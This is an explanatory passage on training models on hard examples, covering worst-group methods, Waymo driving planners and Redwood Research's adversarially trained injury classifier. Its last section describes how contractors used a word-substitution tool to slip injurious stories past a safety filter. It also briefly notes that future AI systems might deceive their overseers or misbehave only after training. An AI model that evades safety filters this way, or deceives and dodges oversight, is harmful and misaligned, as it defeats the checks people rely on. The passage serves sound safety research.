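Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured the failure but did not retrain the detector. Between 2019 and 2022, other researchers developed training methods to address such failures, mostly on benchmarks where the groups were already known. Two of these benchmarks have a shortcut much like the chest drain.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, which the model must tell apart, onto backgrounds of land or water. In the training set, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the task is to say whether the person has blond hair. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. A model can do well on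 average by relying on the background or the person's sex, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the model handles worst.

Instead of the average loss over all examples, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the average loss of the worst group:

minimise max over g of L_g, where L_g = (1/n_g) × (sum of the losses of the n_g examples in group g)

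Blond men make up less than 1% of CelebA, so they have little effect on the ordinary average. Under group DRO, they determine the whole objective whenever their average loss is the highest of any group.

Sagawa and colleagues gave each group a weight. Each training step multiplies a group's weight by a factor that grows with the group's loss, rescales all the weights to add up to 1, and then adjusts the model in proportion to them. A group with a high loss gains influence until its loss falls. Calculating L_g requires knowing which examples belong to group g, so the method needs a group label on every training image. For chest X-rays, a doctor would have to mark the drains in the training set as well as the test set.

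Changing the objective was not enough, because a large network can memorise its training set. The loss of every group then falls close to zero, leaving group DRO with no worst group to improve. On CelebA, both ordinary training and group DRO classified nearly every training image correctly, and both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on new images. Sagawa and colleagues then added a strong penalty on large parameter values, which stops the network from memorising everything, so it can fit some groups better only by fitting others worse. With the penalty, group DRO reached 86.7%, while ordinary training fell to 37.8% because it favoured average accuracy over accuracy on the rare group.

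### Training twice to avoid labelling the groups

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, wanted a similar improvement without group labels on the training data. They used a simple form of hard-example mining, on the assumption that a briefly trained model learns the shortcut first and gets the exceptions wrong:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way for a limited number of passes through the data.
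2. Collect every training example that it misclassifies. This is the error set.
3. Build a new training set with several copies of each example in the error set and one copy of every other example.
4. Train a final model on the new set.

Liu and colleagues reported these accuracies (in per cent):

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
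| Ordinary training | 97.3 | 72.6 | 95.6 | 47.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 93.3 | 86.7 | 88.0 | 81.1 |
| Group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

Both remedies greatly improved accuracy on the worst group but lowered average accuracy. In 100,000 photographs with CelebA's proportions, about 850 would show blond men. A model trained the ordinary way would misclassify about 450 of them, and one trained with Just Train Twice at most 160. But Just Train Twice would raise total errors from 4,400 to 12,000. That is a poor trade for hair colour, where all errors matter equally, but it could be a good one for collapsed lungs if the extra errors were false alarms that a doctor could quickly dismiss.

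The error set was a rough substitute for group labels. On Waterbirds, it included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of the set. On CelebA, it included 94.7% of the blond men, who made up only 9.4% of the set. Blond women made up about three-quarters of the CelebA error set, judging by how often Liu and colleagues found them there. Much of the method's effect on CelebA was therefore to give more weight to blond people of both sexes, which may explain why average accuracy fell so far.

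To test whether the individual errors mattered, Liu and colleagues also replaced every example in the Waterbirds error set with a random example from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%, which suggests that the mined examples helped because of the groups they came from and that their individual difficulty added almost nothing.

Repeated mining made the results worse. When Liu and colleagues updated the error set every 10 passes with the final model's latest mistakes, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped to 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they updated it every 50 passes. Online hard-example mining, which chooses new examples at every step, worked well for object detection. But here the early mistakes were the useful ones because they came from a model that still relied on the shortcut.

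### Wrong labels among the errors

Searching for examples the model gets wrong also turns up mislabelled examples and images too ambiguous for anyone to classify, and Just Train Twice gives them all extra weight.

The effect can be large when the group of interest is rare. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 X-rays, of which 1,000 belong to a rare subgroup and 5,000 have the wrong label. A briefly trained model misclassifies half of the rare subgroup, and its predictions differ from all of the wrong labels. Its error set has 500 useful examples and 5,000 harmful ones. If the developer includes each of these examples 50 times, wrong labels will make up about two-thirds of the final training set.

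Medical labels can be much worse than this. In the collection of bone and joint X-rays, a radiologist found that the original labels marked only 60% of images with degenerative joint disease as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists tend to leave unimportant findings out of their reports, which are often the source of such labels. A model that correctly recognised the disease would appear to be wrong on the other 40%.

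Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, measured the damage on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. At each step, they drew a large batch of images and trained only on the tenth with the highest loss. With correct labels, final accuracy was 42%, against 54% for random selection. After they changed 10% of the labels at random, accuracy was 4% with selection by loss and 50% with random selection. This is a harsher form of mining than Just Train Twice, which keeps every example at least once and picks its error set only once, so the experiment does not show that Just Train Twice would lose as much accuracy.

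Their remedy was to select by reducible loss:

reducible loss = loss under the current model − loss under a model trained only on separate, held-out data

The developer first trains a small model on the held-out data and records its loss on every training example. The reducible loss is the current model's loss on an example minus the small model's. Examples that the current model has already learned have a low loss, so their reducible loss is low too. Mislabelled examples have a high loss under both models, because nothing in the held-out data would lead the small model to predict a wrong label, and the two losses largely cancel. The reducible loss is highest for examples that the current model gets wrong and the small model gets right, since these are evidently learnable. With 10% wrong labels on CIFAR-100, training on examples selected by reducible loss reached 60% accuracy, almost the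 same as with correct labels.

The method takes more computation per step than ordinary training. *No Train No Gain* (2023) lists the extra work: training the second model, running it once over the whole training set, and running the current model on many examples that it will not train on. Mindermann and colleagues found that the method could still save computation overall. On a million clothing photographs from the web, it matched the best accuracy of random selection with 2.7 times less computation, including the computation for the second model.

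Reducible loss has a more serious drawback for rare subgroups. The held-out data will contain few untreated collapsed lungs, so the small model may do badly on them too, and the formula will then treat them like wrong labels. Mindermann and colleagues saw signs of this when they made some CIFAR-100 classes rare. Their method chose examples from those classes somewhat less often than random selection did. They considered this an advantage because their goal was a better average, but acknowledged that the method might neglect minority groups. They suggested using held-out data that represents every group well, which again requires someone to identify the groups.

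### Balancing the groups

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson did not use error mining. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), they first checked what an ordinary Waterbirds model had learned. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the normal test images and 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer, which combines the features found by earlier layers into a decision, gave too much weight to the background.

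They therefore kept the earlier layers and retrained only the last one, on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. Worst-group accuracy reached 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, about the same as group DRO. The images in the small set come from known groups, so the method does not preferentially select mislabeled images. Retraining one layer takes minutes, even with more than a million images.

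Retraining only the last layer works only if the earlier layers have kept the useful features. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024, *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*) point out that networks sometimes discard important features before the last layer. They retrained the classifier on features selected from all layers and report significantly better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. A detector that had learned to recognize chest drains but not the edge of a collapsed lung would need all its layers retrained.

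Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested an even simpler remedy, which is to discard images until every group is as small as the smallest. That leaves 224 images on Waterbirds and 5,548 on CelebA. They gave each method the same chance to find good settings, trying 50 combinations and running each five times. These are some of their worst-group accuracies (in per cent):

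| Method | Group labels on training data | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 85.5 | 79.7 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6 | 75.6 |
| Equal sampling of classes | No | 86.1 | 82.9 |
| Equal-sized groups | Yes | 89.1 | 85.6 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1 | 86.9 |

Ordinary training did far better here than in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where it scored 47.2% on CelebA. With well-chosen settings, Just Train Twice had no clear advantage over ordinary training on either benchmark, and its CelebA score varied widely between runs. Sampling blond and non-blond people equally often, without any mining, gave a higher score. On a third benchmark, of toxic online comments, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 61.3% to 67.8%, but sampling the classes equally achieved almost the same accuracy.

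Methods that used group labels scored a few points higher on both image benchmarks. On Waterbirds, training on 224 balanced images matched or beat methods that used all 4,795. Idrissi and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt the usual advice to collect more data and to question whether the benchmarks represent a real problem.

### Why choosing the settings still needs group labels

Every method in the table has settings to choose, such as how long to train and how strongly to penalise large parameter values. Just Train Twice adds two more settings, the length of the first training run and the number of copies. Developers normally try many combinations and keep the one that does best on a validation set, which is data held back for this purpose.

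Developers who judge by average accuracy will pick a model that neglects the rare group. In Liu and colleagues' CelebA results, ordinary training has a higher average accuracy than Just Train Twice, 95.6% against 88.0%, so a developer who saw only the averages would reject the model that is better for blond men. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings for Just Train Twice by average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, both below ordinary training in the same study. Idrissi and colleagues found the same weakness in all seven methods they tested, which lost 10 to 24 points of worst-group accuracy on average over four benchmarks.

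A small number of labelled examples can be enough. Just Train Twice kept its worst-group accuracy on CelebA with a validation set of 993 images, which would include only eight or nine blond men if they were as rare there as in the training set. On Waterbirds, 119 validation images were enough, but with half as many, worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0%.

Someone who has these labels can also train on them, which Kirichenko and colleagues argue is a better use than merely choosing settings. Their method retrained the last layer on validation images. Either way, someone must know that the group exists. For example, Just Train Twice can improve a detector's results on patients without drains, but only after someone has thought to check for drains.

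### Searching for unknown subgroups

More recent work has returned to finding the groups. Important differences in a model's accuracy may lie outside the categories developers usually compare, such as age and sex, which hospitals record. In mammography, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that a model was more likely to miss abnormalities that appear as architectural distortion, where the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape. This held after the researchers adjusted for breast density, race and age, and race had no significant association with missed abnormalities.

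Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, tested an automatic search for subgroups on a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They clustered the images into 15 groups, using features from a general-purpose image network and the model's own prediction for each image. Accuracy was around 90% in most groups, but the search consistently found some below 60%. Grouping the images by 20 recorded attributes, including patient details, revealed no group that low. The discovered groups did not correspond to sex, age or ethnicity.

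Bissoto and colleagues checked the method against a known answer by adding a fake hospital tag to some X-rays, more often to those with enlarged hearts, and training a model on them. The search found groups whose accuracies matched the tag's true effect, even though it had no information about which images carried the tag.

A group of patients can score low without having anything in common, because the search uses the model's predictions to form the groups and can collect images that the model wrongly calls diseased. In a second test, on photographs of skin, Bissoto and colleagues found a group of 721 harmless marks and 17 malignant ones on which the model's accuracy was just 5%. To score that low, the model must have called nearly all of the harmless marks malignant. The group may be little more than a collection of false alarms, although the researchers chose settings that also kept the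 images in each group visually similar.

Results for small groups are statistically uncertain too. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) also examines a detector of enlarged hearts, which has an accuracy of 87% on 22,281 test images but catches only 47% of the enlarged hearts. Among the 1,696 images that also showed a collapsed lung, it caught 39% of the enlarged hearts, with a margin of error of 25 percentage points, so the true figure could be well above or far below the overall 47%.

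The benchmark results don't show whether training for the worst group helps a clinical model. Waterbirds and CelebA each have one known shortcut, while a hospital's data may have many unknown ones and far less reliable labels. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that group DRO, Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining typically assume the developer can already identify the relevant groups. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that discovered groups could supply the missing group labels, but their study measured failures and did not retrain the model.

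A doctor would still have to decide which of the discovered groups deserve the extra weight. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.76 for degenerative joint disease and 0.77 for collapsed lungs without a drain. They considered poor performance on the joint disease unlikely to matter, because it is rarely a significant or unexpected finding, but they considered poor performance on the collapsed lungs a danger to patients.

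## Self-driving cars and difficult traffic scenes

Defining the worst outcome in driving is easier than deciding which groups of X-rays matter, as doctors had to do. A simulator can detect a collision by checking whether the outlines of two road users overlap, so a program can search millions of recorded scenes for those likely to end in one. *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) describes such a search at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and compares training on the hardest tenth of the data with training on a random tenth and on the whole set.

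The model was a planner, the part of the software that decides how to steer and accelerate once other parts have located the road and everything on it. It learned by imitating more than 14,000 hours of driving by expert drivers and well-tested software, split into over five million ten-second clips. The planner could learn little from most of them. In a random sample, about half the clips showed no other road user moving, and another quarter showed road users who were moving but not necessarily close enough to affect the car.

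### A difficulty score learned from simulated crashes

The usual mining loop would run the planner on every clip and keep the failures, but simulating millions of clips again and again during training is expensive. Waymo already had a large store of simulations, because its engineers test each new planner by putting it in control of the car in recorded clips. Bronstein and colleagues used the results to train a second model that predicts from a recording alone whether a planner will get into trouble:

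1. Draw each clip as two maps seen from above, one with the car's own path and one with the road and everyone else's paths.
2. Train a network to tell whether two maps come from the same clip, which forces it to summarise each scene as a list of numbers.
3. Train a small network to predict from those numbers whether a planner caused a collision or near miss in simulation. It learned from 5,600 clips with such an outcome and 80,000 without.
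4. Score every training clip from 0 to 1 and sort the clips into ten equal groups by score.

The score isn't a probability, because the researchers had discarded most of the harmless clips before training the model. Only the ranking matters.

The simulated failures came from several other planners in different areas, so the score measures how hard a scene is for planners in general. The score also predicted difficulty for the new planner, which had more collisions in the groups with higher scores.

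### The hardest tenth against a random tenth

Developers can test a planner in two ways. An open-loop test compares the path it proposes with the recorded one, and the recording then continues regardless. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives the simulated car. If it drifts to the left, it next sees the road from further left, and a small error can grow into a crash. Bronstein and colleagues ran closed-loop tests on 20,000 randomly chosen clips from a separate period. They trained each version of the planner ten times and report the averages (in per cent):

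| Training data | Collision | Left the route | Left the road | Any of these failures | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clips | 1.46 | 1.38 | 0.73 | 3.33 | 81.2 |
| Random tenth | 1.50 | 1.34 | 0.67 | 3.28 | 81.1 |
| Easiest tenth | 4.15 | 1.14 | 0.98 | 5.91 | 81.9 |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23 | 1.33 | 0.74 | 3.10 | 78.0 |
| Gradual shift to hard clips | 1.25 | 1.19 | 0.74 | 2.92 | 80.5 |

Progress is the distance the planner covered along the route, compared with the distance in the recording. The gradual version began with equal shares of clips from all ten groups and steadily increased the share from the harder ones, until the hardest group supplied about 35%.

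Training on the hardest tenth of the clips led to 18% fewer collisions than training on a random tenth, and 16% fewer than training on all of them. It hardly changed how often the car left its route.

The paper's abstract reports 15% fewer collisions and 14% better route adherence. These figures fit the results for the gradual version, which had about 14% fewer collisions and route failures than training on everything. The share of clips in which the car kept to its route rose only from 98.6% to 98.8%, which could be due to chance. The evidence for fewer collisions is stronger but not overwhelming, since the drop is about twice its standard error.

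The model trained on a random tenth of the data did as well as the one trained on the full set, so ten times as much ordinary data brought no measurable benefit. The full set included more hard scenes, but in the same proportion, so they had no more influence on training. All the models trained for the same 200,000 steps, and a longer run or a larger network might have benefited more from the full set.

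*SAH-Drive* (2025) reports a similar pattern for another planner, STR2, which was scaled up with more parameters and data. STR2 led on a standard test but was only slightly better than an older rule-based planner on a test of rare scenes. The paper attributes this to a lack of rare scenes in the training data.

Bronstein and colleagues also tried a method closer to ordinary hard-example mining, which drew more clips from the groups where the planner's loss was currently highest. With one setting, collisions fell to 1.06% and progress stayed at 81.2%. This was the lowest collision rate among 15 such settings, so luck probably helped. Oversampling hard scenes helped only when it also gave them more weight in training. When the researchers scaled down the loss on the oversampled clips to restore their natural weight, collisions rose to 1.47% with a partial correction and 1.99% with a full one.

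### What happened in easy scenes

In the easier scenes, the planner trained only on the hardest tenth of the data performed about the same as the one trained on a random tenth, or worse. It was especially bad at staying on the road and on its route. Its overall progress also fell by three percentage points. Training on only the hardest 1% gave a total failure rate of 3.66%, higher than with ordinary data, although that training set was also ten times smaller.

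Adding easy clips to the training data undid much of the damage. A planner trained on the hardest and easiest tenths together had a failure rate of 2.94%, almost the same as the gradual version, but used twice as much data. The gradual version also did well in easy scenes, but had more collisions in the hardest scenes than the version trained only on the hardest tenth. Developers therefore have to decide how many collisions in rare scenes to accept in exchange for better performance in common ones.

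### Why imitation teaches little about collisions

Skilled drivers rarely make serious mistakes, so recordings of them contain few collisions and few recoveries from an error. Suppose a driver passes a parked van with half a metre to spare. One planner passes 60 centimetres further away, and another passes 60 centimetres closer and hits the van. A loss that measures only the distance from the driver's path gives both planners the same score. Selecting more clips of skilled drivers passing vans doesn't fix this.

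Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, added reinforcement learning, in which a planner tries actions in simulation and receives a numerical reward for the results. Training maximises

expected total reward + λ × average log-probability of the recorded driver's actions

where λ sets the weight of imitation. The reward is a penalty that begins when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road, and it increases as the gap closes. Imitation covers everything else, such as driving smoothly. If the car strays into a situation that no driver recorded, the reward can still guide it.

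Lu and colleagues selected training scenes with the same difficulty model as Bronstein and colleagues. Their results separate the effect of hard scenes from the effect of the reward. The imitation method in this comparison also trains in closed loop, and failure means a collision or leaving the road (in per cent):

| Method | Training scenes | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenes | Progress |
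|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | All | 7.28 | 2.48 | 99.6 |
| Imitation | Hardest tenth | 4.21 | 2.45 | 96.6 |
| Imitation and reward | All | 3.72 | 3.35 | 95.3 |
| Imitation and reward | Hardest tenth | 2.59 | 2.81 | 87.6 |

The paper's main result is that adding the reward to imitation cut failures on the hardest scenes by 38%, from 4.21% to 2.59%, when both methods trained on the hardest tenth of scenes. Changing the training scenes had an effect of similar size, cutting failures on the hardest 1% by 42% with imitation alone and by 30% with the reward. Each figure is an average of only three training runs.

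When both methods were trained and tested on all scenes, the combined method failed more often than imitation (3.35% against 2.48%), a larger gap than variation between runs would explain. When both were trained on the hardest tenth and tested on all scenes, the gap was small enough to be chance. The combined method also covered noticeably less distance. A car can avoid some collisions by hesitating, and the reward did not encourage it to keep moving. In a smaller experiment, Lu and colleagues found that adding a modest reward for progress increased it greatly without a major loss of safety.

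The combined method trained on the hardest tenth of scenes failed in 2.81% of all test scenes but only 1.76% of the hardest half, which is hard to explain. If both test sets came from the same data, it would have failed in about 3.9% of the easier half. Training only on the hardest scenes is probably not the cause, because the same method trained on all scenes shows the same pattern. The cause may be that the test sets come from different collections of recordings.

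### Searching for rare scenes instead of failures

More recent projects often look for unusual scenes without first checking whether a planner fails on them. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a search of 6.4 million miles of Waymo driving. Automatic rules selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, with situations such as construction zones, complicated junctions, and animals or furniture on the road. Human reviewers then accepted 30% of that selection, leaving 0.03% of the original driving in a dataset of 4,021 clips.

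Xu and colleagues had experts rate three possible paths at chosen moments, then scored planners by how closely their paths matched the highly rated ones. This is fairer than comparing a planner's path with a single recorded one, because a driver often has several good options. But the test is open-loop, so it can't show whether the planner's next few decisions would have led to a crash.

*nuReasoning* (2026) uses a general-purpose AI model to rate clips from 1 to 10. A clip gets a high rating only if something unusual clearly changes what the car does, for example by making it brake or change lanes. This rule removes oddities that don't affect driving, but it could also remove the failures that matter most, in which the car should react to a hazard but doesn't.

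Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLongTail*, tested Alpamayo R1, an NVIDIA driving model, on rare scenes in closed loop. In their main comparison, the original model collided in 58.8% of the rare events. Fine-tuning on 10,000 randomly chosen drives reduced this to 11.1%, and fine-tuning with rare scenes from NVIDIA's data reduced it to zero. Most of the improvement therefore did not require selecting rare scenes. The percentages appear to be based on about 18 events. If so, the difference between 11.1% and zero is only two events.

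Adding rare scenes from Waymo's data improved results in some categories but raised the collision rate at complicated junctions from zero to 12.5%. The Waymo scenes were a poor substitute for the different kinds of rare scenes in the NVIDIA data, which included 62 examples of police officers or workers directing traffic. The Waymo data had none.

### From simulation to the road

The two Waymo studies from 2022 tested their planners in simulation, and their failure rates don't translate into real ones. A collision in 1.46% of ten-second clips would mean one about every 11 minutes of driving. The planners were research versions, and in the main tests the other road users followed their recorded paths. If the planner braked where the original driver hadn't, the car behind might run into it. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of their combined method and found that in 15 of them another road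 user had hit the planner's car because that car had departed from the recording.

Bronstein and colleagues repeated part of their test in busier scenes, with other vehicles that could react. They compared the random tenth with a version that drew about 57% of its clips from the hardest group. The hard-scene version still had a lower collision rate, 1.16% against 1.47%, but it made much less progress, 75.5% against 84.6%. The simulated drivers were learned models, so this is weak evidence about real traffic. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) goes further by giving the surrounding road users instructions that create rare situations, and it reports a gap between planners' standard scores and their performance in those situations.

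Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how hard it can be to confirm on real roads that a software fix has worked. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and stop arm out. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses since the start of the 2025–26 school year, according to its letter on file with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Five of these came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. Waymo announced a recall in December 2025, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its recent fixes were sufficient. Waymo also collected data on the district's buses that month, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). By mid-January the district's count had reached 24.

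In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports from the filing that a majority of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. The failure didn't necessarily become more common, because the later period may have been longer and included more driving. Nobody can calculate the rate before or after the fix without knowing how many buses the cars met. Waymo says that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, that none of the Austin incidents involved a collision, and that it has had no citations since March.

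The fix was a software update that may not have involved training on school bus scenes, so its results do not directly test whether training on hard scenes works. At least one of the later violations also had a different cause. According to federal investigators' preliminary findings, reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), a car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on.

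## A story filter trained on examples written to fool it

The driving researchers could use a simulator to count collisions, but a person usually has to read a story to find a failure in it. In August 2021, Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, started a project in which a language model read three sentences of fan fiction and added a fourth, in which no one was supposed to be injured.

The system paired a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which the researchers had fine-tuned on fan fiction, with a much smaller classifier. The language model proposed continuations, and the classifier scored each one from 0 to 1, where a higher score meant an injury was more likely. If a continuation scored above a set threshold, the system discarded it and generated another, up to 100 times. The researchers trained only the classifier on hard cases, and it failed whenever it let through a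 continuation that contained an injury.

The researchers counted a continuation as injurious if it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed an earlier one to be worse than the prompt suggested. The injury had to be at least as bad as a cut or a bruise, and illness and death also counted. Damage to robots and skeletons did not count. Some cases were unclear, and labellers had to ask about vampires, for example.

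### Why the target was zero failures

Buck Shlegeris announced the project in *Redwood Research's current project*. The aim was a system that never described an injury but whose stories people still judged about as good as unfiltered ones. He was unsure how literally to take "never" and suggested the filter should at least be reliable enough to require some new technique. Surge AI, a data-labelling company whose workers wrote many of the hard cases, puts the target at 99.999% reliability.

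Redwood used injuries as a stand-in for worse harm from future AI systems, which could cause irreversible damage in a few actions, for example by deceiving the people in charge of them. One such action could outweigh any number of successes, and people could not check every action in advance.

In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, a podcast interview, Ziegler, the project's lead researcher, describes two ways a system that behaved well in training could still do harm later. It could wait for a situation that clearly differs from training, or it could misbehave at random, so rarely that testers would probably miss it but often enough that it would eventually happen over years of use. The researchers measured loose counterparts to both: how long people needed to find an input that fooled the classifier, and how often it failed on ordinary stories.

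### Three sources of hard cases

The first classifier, the baseline, was trained on 166,210 snippets, each a prompt and a continuation. About 10% were injurious. To get that many, the researchers searched the fan fiction with simple rules, such as looking for "sliced" near a weapon but not near "bread".

Ordinary hard-example mining would have been slow. With a strict threshold, the baseline let through roughly one injury in 33,000 accepted continuations, and a person would have had to read them all to find it. Ziegler and colleagues therefore paid people to create failures. This is adversarial training, in which someone deliberately looks for inputs that make the model fail and the developer then trains on them. They used a different source of hard cases in each of three rounds:

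1. Manual attacks (1,492 snippets). Contractors wrote a prompt and a continuation from scratch, watched the classifier's score, and submitted the snippet if they considered it injurious and it scored below 0.05.
2. Automatic paraphrases (12,514 snippets). GPT-3, a large language model, rewrote the manual attacks with new names and details. The researchers kept 5 to 10 versions of each that the classifier accepted, and people labelled them.
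3. Tool-assisted rewrites (4,904 snippets). Contractors started from a snippet that was already injurious and edited it, with software to help them, until the score fell below 0.05.

Labellers marked 46% of the manual attacks, 21% of the paraphrases and 62% of the rewrites as injurious, about 6,400 of the 18,910 snippets in total. The classifier had been right to accept most of the others.

The rewriting tool highlights the words that most affect the classifier's score. It finds them by calculating how much the score would change if each word's internal representation changed slightly. When the contractor clicks on a word, the tool lists plausible replacements from another language model, starting with those that lower the score most. The contractor has to choose replacements that keep the injury in the story.

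One recorded attack began with a character who expects to search through a hundred bodies in a building, and the classifier scored it 0.67. After 15 minutes of replacements the score fell to 0.066, and after 23 minutes to 0.002. By then the character was "tearing around like a hundred mummified rotting bodies", and it is doubtful whether the sentence still describes an injury.

Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model to write the attacks. They had no automatic way to check whether a snippet was injurious, so they rewarded the model for snippets on which two classifiers disagreed. The disagreement was often a false alarm by one classifier, and the model's snippets lacked variety.

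More generally, Shlegeris had argued that any program that can tell which snippets the classifier gets wrong would be more useful as part of the filter than as a source of training data. People, by contrast, can contribute knowledge that none of the models has. Ziegler told AXRP that the paper had somewhat overstated this argument, because an automated attacker can still find the snippets most worth showing to people.

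The researchers trained four classifiers, adding one source of hard cases at a time. They kept every training set at 166,210 snippets by randomly removing one ordinary snippet for each hard one they added. The baseline therefore works much like a random-selection control.

### A threshold close to zero

A filter can avoid every failure by rejecting everything, so Ziegler and colleagues also measured how filtering affected the quality of the stories. They showed people a filtered and an unfiltered continuation of the same prompt and asked which was better. If filtering did not reduce quality, people would prefer the filtered version 50% of the time. The researchers chose the lowest threshold at which they could be confident that this figure was at least 48%.

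This allowed thresholds of about 0.002, and the system discarded any continuation that scored higher. The classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets and more than half of the language model's proposed continuations. Yet readers chose the filtered version almost as often as the unfiltered one, preferring it 49.2% to 49.6% of the time.

Most of the reduction in injurious continuations came from the strict threshold. Without a filter, 2.4% of continuations were injurious. The researchers estimated that the baseline classifier, which was trained without any adversarial examples, cut this to 0.003% at that threshold, a factor of about 800.

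A story can go in many directions, and rejecting half of them still leaves plenty of good ones. Ziegler expects such a strict filter would do more damage on a task with a narrow goal, where few outputs succeed. The quality test was also fairly easy, because most fan fiction has no fighting. For some violent prompts, the filter rejected all 100 continuations and the system produced nothing.

### Twice as long to find a failure

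To test the classifiers, contractors spent 14 days attacking all four with the rewriting tool. Each contractor got a randomly chosen classifier each day and did not know which one it was. Other people then checked that the successful snippets were injurious. In a smaller experiment, contractors also attacked the first and last classifiers without the tool. These are the average times per successful attack, in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals:

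| | Baseline | Trained on all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |
| Without the tool | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |

Adversarial training therefore doubled the time contractors needed to break the classifier with the tool, and slightly more than doubled it without. These gains are too large to be chance, but they are small compared with the original aim. A contractor with the tool could break the final classifier in 26 minutes, only a little longer than an unaided contractor needed to break the baseline.

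Ziegler and colleagues found little sign that repairing one weakness in the classifier created another. The final classifier caught most of the rewrites that had fooled earlier versions. The rewrites that fooled it also fooled the earlier versions nearly as often, so most of its remaining weaknesses were already present in those versions.

The successful attacks on the final classifier also seemed somewhat milder. One researcher rated ten snippets per classifier for severity without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The worst one against the baseline was about a man who had lost a hand. The worst one against the final classifier was about a woman who arrives in the afterlife and sees her father there, which implies that he had died. One person's ratings of ten snippets per classifier are weak evidence, and a researcher using the same tool later got far worse injuries past the filter.

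### Two or three misses in 100,033 snippets

To measure the failure rate on ordinary stories, Ziegler and colleagues had people label 100,033 new snippets, this time without searching for violence. The snippets contained 2,447 injuries. The classifier trained with manual attacks missed three of them, and the other three classifiers, including the baseline, missed two each.

This test had almost no chance of showing an improvement, because the baseline already missed so few injuries. Even if the final classifier had caught all 2,447, that result would still be compatible with a miss rate of about one in 800 by the 3/n rule, which is higher than the baseline's observed rate of about one in 1,200. By the same arithmetic that Kaur used for chatbots, detecting a halving of the baseline's rate would have required about 45,000 injuries. Finding that many at their natural frequency would have meant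 labelling nearly two million snippets.

The labels were not precise enough either. Two people labelled each snippet, and they disagreed on 391, more than a hundred times the number of misses at stake. Only four different snippets account for all the misses, and the researchers considered just one of them clearly injurious, a snippet that mentions in passing that a character called Alex had died. Only the final classifier caught that snippet, but it missed another that the baseline had caught, in which a man called Logan hadn't looked well the last time someone saw him, though he may only have been drunk.

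The researchers also compared the classifiers at looser thresholds, where there were many misses to count instead of two or three, and again saw no meaningful difference. This is better evidence that training on the attacks neither helped nor harmed the classifier on ordinary stories. Harm was possible because attacks had replaced more than a tenth of its ordinary training data.

### A less favourable account

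Redwood first presented the results as progress. That September, in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022), Ziegler wrote that the earlier announcement's tone had been too positive and that the project had fallen well short of its target. Failures could still be found by random sampling, and adversarial training had not reduced their rate.

Glaring failures also remained. After the paper came out, a colleague spent about 40 minutes using the rewriting tool to alter a peaceful garden scene. The result included "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly", followed by incoherent text about patrol vehicles and nighttime spying. The final classifier scored it 0.10%, below the 0.18% threshold, so the filter would have let it through.

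Redwood also tested the classifier on tool-assisted rewrites held out for validation, to check whether it had learned its training material. At the ordinary threshold of 50%, the classifier called more than 99% of them safe, although people had labelled 79% of the rewrites in the training set as positive. The 79% probably includes rewrites marked "unsure".

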